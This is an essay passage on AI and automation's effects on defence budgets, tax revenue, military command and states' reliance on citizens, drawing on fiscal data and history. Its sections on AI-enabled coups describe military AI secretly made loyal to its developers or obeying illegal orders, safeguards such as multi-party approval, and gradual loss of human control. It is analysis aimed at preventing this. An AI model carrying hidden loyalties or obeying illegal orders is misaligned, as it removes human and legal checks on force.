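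The 27 EU countries together spent 2.2% of GDP on defence in 2025 and expected to spend 2.4% in 2026, according to the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026). In 2023, before much of the recent increase, defence made up only 2.7% of their government spending (La Rocca, 2025, *Defence, EU governments increased spending by 12 per cent in 2023*).

In 2025 NATO members promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go to core defence, and up to 1.5% can go to related purposes such as protecting power lines and computer networks. NATO (2026) puts core spending by Canada and the European members at 2.3% of GDP in 2025, up from 1.4% in 2014. NATO estimates 2.53% for 2026, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian research centre. Five members expect to exceed 3.5% in 2026, and all except Greece border Russia. In Britain,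 France and Italy, lack of money is the main obstacle to spending more.

### What else the money has to cover

Other programmes already take up most of the revenue. The table below shows US federal figures as percentages of GDP, from the CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

| | Average, 1976–2025 | 2025 | 2036, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Social Security | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
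| Major health programmes | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Interest | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Revenue left for everything else | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Defence | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Over the past 50 years, federal revenue has on average covered pensions, health care, interest and defence, with 3% of GDP left over. In 2025 revenue fell slightly short of those four costs, and the government borrowed for everything else. By 2036 it would also have to borrow for three quarters of its defence spending. These projections assume that wages remain at 42% of GDP, so they exclude any revenue losses that automation might cause. Interest could reach 6.9% of GDP by 2056 and take up 37% of revenue.

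Europe's main spending commitments are pensions and health care. EU governments spent 27.3% of GDP on social benefits in 2024, according to EU Reporter's *EU social benefits expenditure up 7% in 2024* (2025). Old-age benefits made up 41.5% of that, or about 11% of GDP, roughly five times what the same countries spend on defence. In *Long-Term Spending Pressures in Europe*, Eble, Pitt and colleagues (2025) project that pensions, health care, climate policy, defence and interest could together add 5¾% of GDP to yearly spending in Europe's advanced economies by 2050.

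### How a shortfall would unfold

Few economists have studied AI and the funding of defence together. Dynan and colleagues leave national security out of their paper, and Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash mention an arms race only as one cost among several. Binder and Tom Davidson write about industrial and military strength rather than budgets. The likely course of a shortfall in defence funding must therefore be inferred from work on taxes and from what governments do now when they need more weapons.

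The shortfall would begin because the government would lose taxes on wages before it collected taxes on profits. Suppose that in one year wages worth 5% of British GDP turn into profits. At the average tax rates given earlier, the government loses 2.3% of GDP in taxes on wages and eventually recovers about 1.4% from the profits. If the displaced workers receive benefits worth 40% of their former pay, the benefits cost another 2% of GDP. The deficit grows by 4.3% of GDP at first, and by about 3% once the government collects the tax on profits. Britain spends 2.4% of GDP on its armed forces, so even abolishing them would not close the gap. If most of the workers quickly found similar jobs, however, the gap would be small.

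Defence would then compete with benefits for money. In the United States, benefits have an advantage because the government pays them automatically to everyone who qualifies, while Congress has to approve most defence spending every year. A serious threat can give defence priority instead. Russia's budget for civilian social policy has shrunk steadily since 2022, while its military spending has risen every year.

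President Trump's 2027 budget request shows how far a government might try to favour defence over other spending. Trump asked for $1.5 trillion for defence, an increase of 66%, and proposed no changes to taxes. According to the CBO's *An Analysis of Spending Proposals in the President's 2027 Budget* (2026), the plan would add $2.4 trillion to regular defence spending over ten years and take $2.6 trillion from other programmes that Congress funds annually. Spending on those programmes would fall to 1.4% of GDP by 2036, but it never fell below 3.1% between 1962 and 2025.

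Congress has been reluctant to approve the $1.5 trillion request. By late October, defence officials were working on a budget closer to $1.1 trillion, as Rainey (2026) reported in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion, or 3.22% of GDP.

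Governments that can neither raise taxes nor cut benefits usually borrow. In a typical military build-up, defence spending rises by 2.7% of GDP over two and a half years and governments borrow about two thirds of the money, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026*. The IMF also found that public debt rises by about 7% of GDP within three years, or by about 14% in wartime, when social spending also falls. In 2025 Germany exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from its limit on government borrowing. The EU has also offered its members defence loans and relaxed its limits on their deficits.

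Many European countries would start with little room to borrow. In *A three-pillar strategy to finance Europe's growing public demands*, Eyraud, Gandhi and colleagues estimate that public debt in the average European country would double in 15 years without new policies. To prevent this without other reforms, a government would have to cut spending or raise taxes by about 5% of GDP over five years. Even with moderate reforms, about a quarter of the countries would need larger cuts or tax rises than countries have managed in the past.

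A government that can't borrow any more has to cut its forces or turn to someone rich enough to help. An AI company could pay its taxes years in advance, lend money, or supply drones and computing on credit. The government would need the same help again the next year, so any of these would make it reluctant to tax or regulate the company.

The Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II made a bargain of this kind in 1625. He was short of money for the Thirty Years War, and a Bohemian nobleman, Albrecht von Wallenstein, offered to raise an army largely at his own expense. Wallenstein's estates supplied the troops with bread, boots and weapons, and his soldiers extracted payments from the districts they occupied. Ferdinand could not repay him in cash, so he gave him the duchy of Mecklenburg. Ferdinand dismissed Wallenstein in 1630 under pressure from other princes, but had to recall him when Sweden began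 winning the war. In 1634 Ferdinand suspected him of treason and had him killed, but he could do this only because enough of Wallenstein's officers sided with the emperor.

### Matching a stronger rival

The amount a state needs to spend on defence also depends on its rivals. Suppose a state produces 100 units a year and its rival produces 400, the lead that a two-year head start gives when output doubles every year. If the rival spends 2% of its output on arms, or 8 units, the smaller state has to spend 8% of its own output to match it. If the smaller state collects 10 units in tax and owes 6 in benefits and interest, the remaining 4 would pay for only half of that and leave nothing for courts, schools or police. To match its rival fully, it would need revenue of at least 14% of its output.

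The state could borrow the missing 4% of output each year. Leaving interest aside, its debt would level off at about twice the country's yearly output if the economy grew by 2% a year. If output doubled every year, debt would never exceed 8% of output, because earlier loans would halve as a share of output each year. But lenders would probably demand very high interest in such an economy. If the interest rate equalled the growth rate, the ratio of debt to output would rise by 4 percentage points every year without limit.

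Spending more on arms also leaves less for investment. In *The Economics of War*, Chakraborty (2026) uses a simple growth model in which the growth rate is

*g* = *s*(1 − *m*)*A* − *δ*

Here *m* is the share of output that goes to the military, *s* is the share of the remaining output that people invest, *A* is the output from each unit of capital, and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose *s* times *A* is 80% and *δ* is 10%, which gives growth not far below the pace Binder calculates. The rival, with a military share of 2%, grows by 68.4% a year, while the smaller state, with a share of 8%, grows by 63.6%. After ten years the rival's output is 5.3 times the smaller state's instead of four times, and the smaller state has to spend 10.7% of its output to match the rival's military spending.

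Chakraborty also gives a version in which military research raises productivity, so growth is fastest when the military takes about 3% of output. The 3% figure is weak evidence, because Chakraborty chose the numbers to produce this peak instead of estimating them from data. In this version too, growth is well below its peak when the military takes 8% of output.

Few states try to match their strongest rival alone. Four allies of equal size could match the rival in this example by spending 2% each. A state with nuclear missiles on submarines may be able to deter an attack with far fewer conventional weapons. The example describes a state that has neither allies nor a nuclear deterrent, or one whose rival can intercept its missiles.

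### Owners who defend their own sites

The owners of data centres and robot factories would have good reason to protect themselves if a government could not protect them. Suppose a company expects drone attacks on its data centre to cost it £100 million a year. For £20 million a year, it can buy guns and jammers that cover only the site and prevent half the damage. The company would buy them because they would save it £50 million a year, a net gain of £30 million.

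A national system of radar and long-range interceptors might cost £1 billion a year and prevent £3 billion of damage across the country. It would be worth building, but the company won't build it if its own share of the benefit is only £60 million. Once the company has its own guns, the national system would save it even less, so it has more reason to oppose a tax to pay for one.

A company's private defences give little or no protection to people outside its site. They may even put those people in more danger, since an attacker who cannot hit the company's data centre may bomb the nearby town's power station instead. Private guards also cannot replace border defences or alliances.

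If a few companies together received more than a third of the benefit, they could gain by paying for the national system jointly, but a poor region with no data centres might get no interceptors.

From the 1860s, Pennsylvania let railways, and then mining and steel companies, hire guards with the legal powers of police officers. The companies used them to guard mines and break strikes, so people in mining towns had police who took orders from their employer. The state founded its own police force in 1905 and ended the company police in the 1930s. Defence against a foreign army would cost a company much more than keeping order at home. Governments can also forbid private defences. US law, for example, generally bars private owners from shooting down or jamming drones.

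### Cheaper weapons

Automation could make defence much cheaper, because the price of a drone or a shell would fall towards the cost of its materials and energy.

Replacing soldiers with machines would leave most defence spending in place. According to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, the US Senate's defence bill provides $202.9 billion for service members' pay and benefits, about a fifth of the total. Replacing every soldier could therefore save at most that share, minus the cost of the machines. In the EU, military and civilian staff account for 31.4% of defence spending. This share has been falling because EU countries raised investment in equipment and research by 75% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of personnel grew by only 3.8%.

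Armed forces have been slow to give up expensive weapons. The Senate bill sets aside $1.9 billion for new types of munition, most of them cheap, and $40.6 billion for nine established missiles. Russia has moved further towards cheaper weapons, and began buying them in large numbers, especially drones, as its losses mounted in Ukraine. SIPRI estimates that its military spending still rose by another 5.9% in 2025, partly because sanctions forced it to pay new suppliers higher prices.

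Cheap weapons also help the attacker. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers cost tens of thousands of dollars each. If drones become ten times cheaper for everyone, the rival in the earlier example can buy ten times as many with its 8 units, so the smaller state still has to spend 8% of its output to match it. Lower prices are most useful to a state that needs a fixed amount of protection, such as enough mines and missiles to deter an invasion.

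### Growth

A growing economy can support a larger army without a higher tax burden. China's military spending rose by 62% after inflation between 2016 and 2025 but stayed at 1.7% of GDP.

Dynan and colleagues make this argument for the United States. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, the spending that Congress approves each year falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. About half of this spending is for defence. If the economy would otherwise have grown by about 1.6% a year, the spending would still buy roughly 40% more in 2056 than in 2025.

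Faster growth explains only a small part of the fall. Even without the extra growth, the CBO expects the same category of spending to shrink to 4.8% of GDP by 2036, mainly because it assumes the spending will rise only in line with prices. Dynan and colleagues make the same assumption for the first ten years. But defence spending has shown no trend as a share of US GDP for three decades.

Growth also doesn't help a smaller state match a larger rival that grows just as fast. If both economies became ten times larger, the smaller state would still need to spend 8% of its output on defence to match the larger one. Growth would help only if the smaller state grew faster than its rival or could defend itself with a fixed number of weapons.

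### Taking weapons instead of money

A state that is short of money can still order factories to make weapons. In February 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars, and the car companies switched to tanks, lorries and aircraft engines. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still lets the president make companies put military orders ahead of other orders.

These powers get weapons built sooner, but the government still has to pay for them. During the Second World War it paid partly by extending the income tax to most workers. The number of Americans who paid the tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to about 43 million in 1945. After full automation, the government would have no such group of new taxpayers.

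Under a tax in kind, the government takes goods without paying for them. It could claim 8% of every robot factory's working hours and use them to make drones. As with payment in shares, owners could not avoid the tax by reinvesting everything they earn. Owners whose facilities cannot make weapons, such as data centres, would have to contribute computing or electricity instead.

During the American Civil War, the Confederate government's paper money was rapidly losing value, so from 1863 it taxed farmers in kind, taking a tenth of their crops. The tax helped to feed the army, but farmers resented it and some hid their harvests, while part of the food rotted in depots before anyone could move it. A state that taxes in kind needs officials who can find the goods and enough force to collect them. If factory owners' guards were stronger than the government's forces, the government might be unable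 to collect either goods or money.

### When states ran out of money for soldiers

Several states in history have lost their revenue first and control of armed force afterwards. The Western Roman Empire lost Carthage to the Vandals in 439, and with it some of the richest provinces it still taxed. About five years later, the emperor Valentinian III admitted in a law that his taxpayers could not supply enough to feed and clothe even the existing army. He introduced a sales tax of one twenty-fourth, but it did not make up for the loss. The government came to rely increasingly on allied troops under their own leaders. In 476 such troops in Italy demanded land. When the government refused, their commander, Odoacer, deposed the emperor and ruled Italy himself. Civil wars and invasions also weakened the empire, so lost revenue explains only part of its collapse.

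The Abbasid caliphate in Baghdad is a closer parallel to a state that depends on a few large payers. In the early tenth century, provincial governors kept more and more of the taxes they collected. One of them, Ibn Ra'iq, withheld the revenue of southern Iraq until the caliph al-Radi could no longer pay his soldiers. In 936 al-Radi gave him command of the army and control of tax collection. Other commanders then fought over the position, and in 945 the Buyids, a military family from northern Iran, captured Baghdad. They left the caliph his title and soon began paying their troops with the right to collect taxes from particular lands.

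Money from a few sources can also weaken a state while it is still coming in. The sociologist Miguel Centeno tested Tilly's theory on nineteenth-century Latin America in *Blood and Debt* (1997). Wars there produced deficits, as they had in Europe, but governments, with one prominent exception, did not respond by raising taxes on their own people. They borrowed abroad instead, and when lenders refused, they could sell access to a commodity. Centeno concluded that war leads to stronger tax systems only if rulers have no easier source of money and the economy produces enough to tax.

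Peru's government earned income from guano, seabird droppings that European farmers bought as fertiliser. This income let it abolish a head tax in the mid-1850s, put off modernising its other taxes and borrow heavily. It defaulted on its foreign debt in 1876 as the best deposits ran out. Three years later Peru went to war with Chile, and lost both the war and its nitrate-rich province of Tarapacá. Chile's government then came to depend on nitrates, which together with iodine supplied half of its revenue by 1900.

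A government that funded its armed forces with payments from a few AI companies could likewise neglect its other taxes and be unprepared if the payments stopped. Rich countries have far better tax administrations than Peru had, but these rely largely on employers deducting tax from wages.

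## Who commands force when soldiers are replaced by machines

Rulers have so far needed soldiers to use their weapons, and this limits them in two ways. Rulers have to recruit soldiers and reward them with pay, land, pensions or political rights, and the more soldiers a war takes, the more people they have to satisfy. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials sent troops into Moscow to take power, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

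A ruler can sometimes get around a refusal by finding someone else to carry out the order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the army into the city. In 1973 President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general resigned rather than fire the prosecutor who was investigating Nixon, and the next official in line carried out the order. But refusals still delay a ruler and alert the public, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

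Machines that fight could free a ruler from both limits. The size of the effect would depend partly on how much rulers conceded in the past because they needed soldiers.

### How railways created the mass army

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. It records the size of each country's army, the share of the population that served and how the troops were recruited. The comparison covers only years of war and uses 443 observations, each for one country in one year.

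| Century | Average army in wartime | Average share of population serving |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The study attributes the jump mainly to transport. Before railways, an army fed itself largely from the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they stayed in one place. An army of millions could not have fed itself at all. France made the first major military use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859. Trains could bring food and ammunition from far behind the front, and the telegraph let generals command much larger forces.

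Wartime armies were about 2 million larger on average after 1859, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more soldiers, depending on what else the researchers took into account. This link would be misleading if countries built more railways because they expected war, but the researchers cite evidence that governments facing threats tended to take over existing railways rather than build longer ones.

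Onorato and colleagues found no general increase in army size or mobilisation after 1789, although many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution, which called on the whole nation to fight. Even in France, the call-up of 1793 was brief, and Napoleon again let rich men pay substitutes to serve for them. Nationalism may have mattered more later. Literacy, which the researchers used as a rough measure of nationalism, was associated with larger armies only where railway networks were extensive.

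Very large armies also changed recruitment. If a tenth of the population serves and half normally works, the army takes a fifth of all workers, and paying them the average wage would cost a quarter of what everyone else earns. Conscription avoids most of that cost by taking people's labour as a tax in kind. Most European powers had conscripted poorer men long before, but apart from Prussia they made service universal only after railways had spread: Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916.

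From about 1970, precision weapons made large armies less useful, since a missile could hit a target hundreds of kilometres away without an army nearby. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners worried that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to send a mass army across Europe. In the study, wartime armies after 1970 were about 1.2 million smaller, and the share of the population serving fell almost to its level before 1859.

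The evidence is weaker for precision weapons than for railways. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the estimated effect of acquiring cruise missiles ranges from about 400,000 to 3.7 million fewer soldiers. Substituting nuclear weapons for cruise missiles gives similar results, so the study cannot show which technology made the difference. The railway results also change noticeably when both world wars are excluded. Still, the study gives good reason to think that mass armies belonged to a particular stage of technology, and that governments stopped needing them well before AI.

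### Whether mass war made the rich pay

Mass armies appear to have changed who paid for wars. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) compares top income tax rates over time within each of 20 countries from 1800 to 2013, after removing changes common to all the countries in the same five-year period. Mobilising for a mass war was associated with a top rate about 17 percentage points higher in the next five-year period, or 15 points when the estimate accounts for each country's previous rate. In the United States, the top rate rose from 7% to 77% during the First World War, according to figures Michigan Radio quotes from the pair's earlier research.

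Giving all men the vote had no such effect. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) found the same pattern for inheritance taxes. A study by Juliana Londoño Vélez, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), also links higher top tax rates to wars in which more than 2% of the population served.

The rich paid more, and not only because everyone did. The table uses figures from a 1943 study, cited by Scheve and Stasavage, to show all taxes as a percentage of income in Britain.

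| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| £1,000 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 11.8 | 32.2 |
| £10,000 | 8.0 | 42.5 | 39.1 | 68.3 |
| £50,000 | 8.4 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 90.7 |

Scheve and Stasavage attribute the increase to beliefs about fairness. When the state made poorer men risk their lives, people thought the rich should give up money in return. Canada's finance minister, for example, rejected an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, trade unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth", and by July the government had introduced an income tax bill.

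Governments also needed the money, and war debts sometimes exceeded 150% of GDP. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) separated the two explanations by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same national debt. He matched the home addresses of nearly 840,000 soldiers who died in the First World War to parliamentary constituencies. For each percentage point increase in the death rate among a constituency's conscripts, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament for places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. This is good evidence that sacrifice mattered, but Tchaouchev does not rule out that debt mattered too.

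Mass war affected taxes on the rich differently across countries. *War mobilization or war destruction?* (Haffert 2019) found that countries with heavy war damage raised these taxes much less, because they wanted private capital for rebuilding. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin 2020) concludes that mass war raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the resources to prevent it. Elections may also have mattered. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's estimates, mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by 1 point elsewhere, though another estimate shows a much smaller difference.

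The legal scholar Daniel Hemel, reviewing Scheve and Stasavage's book, doubts that fairness explains why high tax rates lasted. His *Taxation as Compensation* points out that the top US rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War and fell to 70% just as more troops went to Vietnam. Many of the middle-aged men who paid those rates had fought in the Second World War. Inertia may partly explain why the rates lasted. Scheve and Stasavage's second method implies that about half of a wartime increase would remain after 15 years, but it does not explain why.

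Hemel suggests that bargaining power may explain wartime taxes on the rich better than fairness does. In the world wars, governments needed more young men than the rich could supply, so everyone else could demand more in return for serving. Automated forces would remove both reasons for these taxes, because the government would have no conscripts to compensate and would not need anyone's service. Debt would remain a reason to tax the rich, since a war between machines could still be very expensive. But if Dorr and Shin are right, owners made much richer by automation would be better able to resist such taxes.

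### Forces loyal to one person

In a democracy, a leader who no longer needed soldiers might have less reason to share wealth, but he would still have to win elections. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers whether he could stay in power without winning them. Even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems that replaced those people could be "singularly loyal" to one person, who could then seize and keep power without anyone's cooperation. Strikes would also have less effect if machines could do the strikers' work, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him.

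Davidson and colleagues do not think military AI would be loyal to one person by default, and they expect strong pressure to make it follow the law. But they give several reasons that pressure might fail. Leaders want obedient systems even when they are not planning a coup, and a war or the fear of one can rush new weapons into service. It is also hard to specify what the AI should do when authorities disagree. In one of their scenarios, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first, and the robots then follow some illegal orders.

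The developers of an AI system might also secretly design it to keep serving them after the government had tested and deployed it. Alternatively, a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Neither is in military use today. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power. They argue that rules must be in place before the machines are, because a leader who already commands a loyal force can ignore new rules.

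### Rules for automated forces

Davidson and colleagues propose that military AI should obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. An AI system might do this more reliably than soldiers, because nobody could bribe it or threaten its family.

Copies of one AI system would also tend to respond alike, which could make a coup easier or harder. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12%, though it is probably higher in practice because officers watch one another. If 20 units run the same AI and it has a 90% chance of accepting the order, the chance that all of them obey is close to 90%. But if the AI reliably refuses illegal orders, the plotter gets no units.

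Whether software constrains a commander more tightly than custom depends on who can change the software and who decides what is legal. A ruler who controls the legislature and the courts can make an order lawful, and an AI system may not have enough information to recognise a false justification. A human officer can be fooled too, but he often knows the city he is told to attack.

A second proposal is to divide command so that no one person controls enough force to take over. Orders could pass through several officials or need approval from several, and judges might have a veto. Requiring more approvals makes a coup harder but can delay a response to a real attack. Suppose each official has a 10% chance of supporting an illegal order and a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

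| Who must approve | Chance that an illegal order passes | Chance that nobody can authorise an urgent response |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 5% |
| All three officials | 0.1% | 14% |
| Any two of three officials | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring approval from any two of three officials is better in both respects than relying on one. The calculation assumes that the officials decide independently. If a president chose all three for their loyalty, three approvals would offer little more protection than one.

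Davidson and colleagues also want to share oversight. Legislators from all major parties and independent auditors would learn what military AI can do, what instructions it follows and who is using it. Several companies would supply the systems, so no single developer could build a hidden loyalty into all of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes an international version, with data centres and chip supply spread across democratic countries.

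Contracts could also help because, as Davidson and colleagues note, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how limited that protection is, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead. Using several suppliers guards against a disloyal developer, but also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses its demands.

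A leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Davidson and colleagues reply that some leaders might attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. Leaders also have a selfish reason to accept limits, since an army that obeys any president will obey the next one, who may be a rival.

### Whether democracy depends on the soldier

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay written during the Iran war of 2026, argues that democracy was rare in the centuries when trained, armoured horsemen dominated war, because a small elite could supply them. Firearms then gave the advantage to large numbers of ordinary men, whom knights could no longer control, and democracies spread. If smart weapons and information now decide wars, governments may be able to fight without popular support and to find and kill dissenters cheaply.

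The timing of these military changes fits poorly with the rise of democracy. One reader objected that archers, pikemen and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most democracies appeared. The essay also mentions the mass call-up of revolutionary France, but Onorato and colleagues date the mass army to the age of railways. Mass armies also didn't always bring democracy, since Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 and remained an autocracy.

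Another reader proposed that soldiers' power depends on how hard they are to replace, not on how many of them fight. Untrained peasants have little power even in a large army, while skilled soldiers with some wealth and education can organise and make demands. Athens depended on its heavy infantry, who were also voters, and on skilled rowers for its warships. On this view, drones could favour democracy if armies needed many capable young engineers to operate them, and weaken it if a few companies' AI operated them instead.

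Recent history suggests that democracies can survive without mass armies. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both remained democracies. The US armed forces now have about 1.3 million people on active duty, or roughly 0.4% of the population. But professional soldiers can still disobey orders, and no democracy has yet relied on armed forces that cannot, so this history provides little evidence about whether a democracy would survive with such forces.

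Relying on soldiers also makes war more painful for voters. *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by US Army major Bradley Craycraft, argues that the mass army forced governments to seek public support and that autonomous weapons would remove the need for it. If no soldiers die, he argues, politicians can fight small wars indefinitely. Craycraft thinks volunteer armies and long-range strikes had already begun to reduce the need for public support. The essay is an opinion piece with no data on how voters respond, and an enemy could still harm voters by attacking cities or shipping.

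Automated forces would still depend on people for some time. The US Air Force has needed more than 150 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts, to keep a single Predator drone on patrol around the clock. Any of them could refuse to help with a coup, although a plotter would need far fewer people than a traditional army requires. This protection would weaken as robots took over repair and supply, and would largely disappear if production were fully automated.

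Cheap drones may also help people fight a government. Craycraft writes that a $3,000 commercial drone carrying an explosive can disable a tank. But a government with automated factories could build far more drones than a resistance movement could, and better defences against them. Cheap weapons therefore help the weaker side most when both sides can buy them and neither can produce them in very large numbers.

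Several readers of the *Rifleman* essay argued that winning battles is easier than governing afterwards. Insurgents can sabotage mines, power lines and factories for years, so a ruler needs enough people to accept his authority. One reader thought no practical number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Others replied that many wars aim only to destroy an enemy's weapons, which doesn't require occupying territory.

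The argument about insurgents is strongest while a ruler needs people to run the economy. If robots did the work, he might need to hold only the sites that produced energy, materials and machines. He could then leave the surrounding population alone, or use extreme violence against it with little economic loss. Human soldiers have sometimes refused to carry out massacres, which is one reason replacing them matters even where a resistance movement could survive.

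### Automated forces in late 2026

No country is known to have put an army under AI control. Ukraine has gone furthest in replacing soldiers' firepower with machines, and by most estimates drones have caused the majority of recent casualties on both sides. People still fly most of these drones remotely, though some can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the connection. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions using only drones and ground robots, but its soldiers operated them from a distance.

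Armies that use drones still need infantry. Ukraine and Russia have both kept hundreds of thousands of people under arms, and Ukraine has struggled to recruit enough soldiers to hold its trenches. The *Rifleman* essay treats the war as a contest between drones and riflemen, but as one of its readers pointed out, each side uses both.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven, an AI system that combines intelligence and suggests what to strike, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Officers had probably reviewed many of the targets before the war, but at about one target every 86 seconds, they could give little new thought to each.

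One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

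Rules on human authorisation leave governments considerable freedom. A Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new types before the military develops and fields them, but the directive does not require a person to approve every target. Because it is the department's own policy, a defence secretary can change it without Congress. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called in 2023 for one by 2026.

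These rules are mainly meant to prevent machines from killing without human control, and they do little to limit how much force one person can command. A general who used an automated army to seize the capital and personally approved every shot would satisfy a requirement for human authorisation.

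## Whether states would still serve citizens they do not need

If a government replaced its lost wage taxes with money from automated production, it could keep paying for schools, hospitals and pensions. Citizens would then depend for much of their income on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue.

States and their citizens currently depend on each other. In 1990 the British government extended the poll tax, a flat charge on nearly every adult, from Scotland to England and Wales. Millions of people refused to pay, and Conservative members of Parliament feared losing their seats. Margaret Thatcher resigned as prime minister that November, and four months later her successor's government announced that it would abolish the tax. The protesters could withhold both money and votes, but if automated production funded the government, citizens would have only their votes to withhold.

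### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, argue that governments in this position would stop investing in people. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments and large companies invest in people because people bring them taxes or profits, or can help to remove them from power.
2. AI that can do nearly all work will bring in taxes and profits without people.
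3. AI will also replace soldiers, police and officials, so people will find it harder to threaten their rulers.
4. Governments and companies will therefore invest less in people.

Suppose a government spends £100,000 on a girl's education, which raises her lifetime earnings by £400,000. If it taxes the extra earnings at 40%, it collects £160,000 and gains £60,000, ignoring interest. If AI does the work she would have done, the government collects nothing and loses the whole £100,000. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents still wanted human teachers, this would not give anyone a financial reason to fund the schools.

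*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and worse government than other countries. It predicts a stronger effect from AI. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run their armies and ministries. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might also fall behind one that did not.

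### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about states and extends it to the economy and culture. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but they also have influence because the institutions can't function without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen these institutions function without people.

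In the economy, companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. As wages shrank, more companies would sell to other companies and to AI systems. In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems wrote ideas and passed them on to each other. In government, AI could draft, interpret and enforce laws, until few citizens understood them.

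Each change makes the others harder to resist. A company that replaces its workers can use some of the extra profit to lobby against limits on automation and win over the public, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect cigarettes. Using one institution to correct another can also backfire. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the loss of wages, but it also gains power over them just as it stops needing them.

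The two works differ on who ends up in control. Drago and Laine expect powerful people to run the automated economy, at least for a while, and ordinary people to lose out. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners and ministers could lose control as well. A director who checks every decision may lose business to a rival who lets AI decide, so directors would hand over more decisions until they could no longer follow what their companies were doing. This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. Giving every citizen shares would therefore do much to solve the problem Drago and Laine describe, but much less to solve the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the shareholders would own companies that nobody really directed.

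Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and the expectation of very advanced AI might cause upheaval before it arrives. Some workers have already fought back. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months in 2023, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment (Dorrell, *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*).

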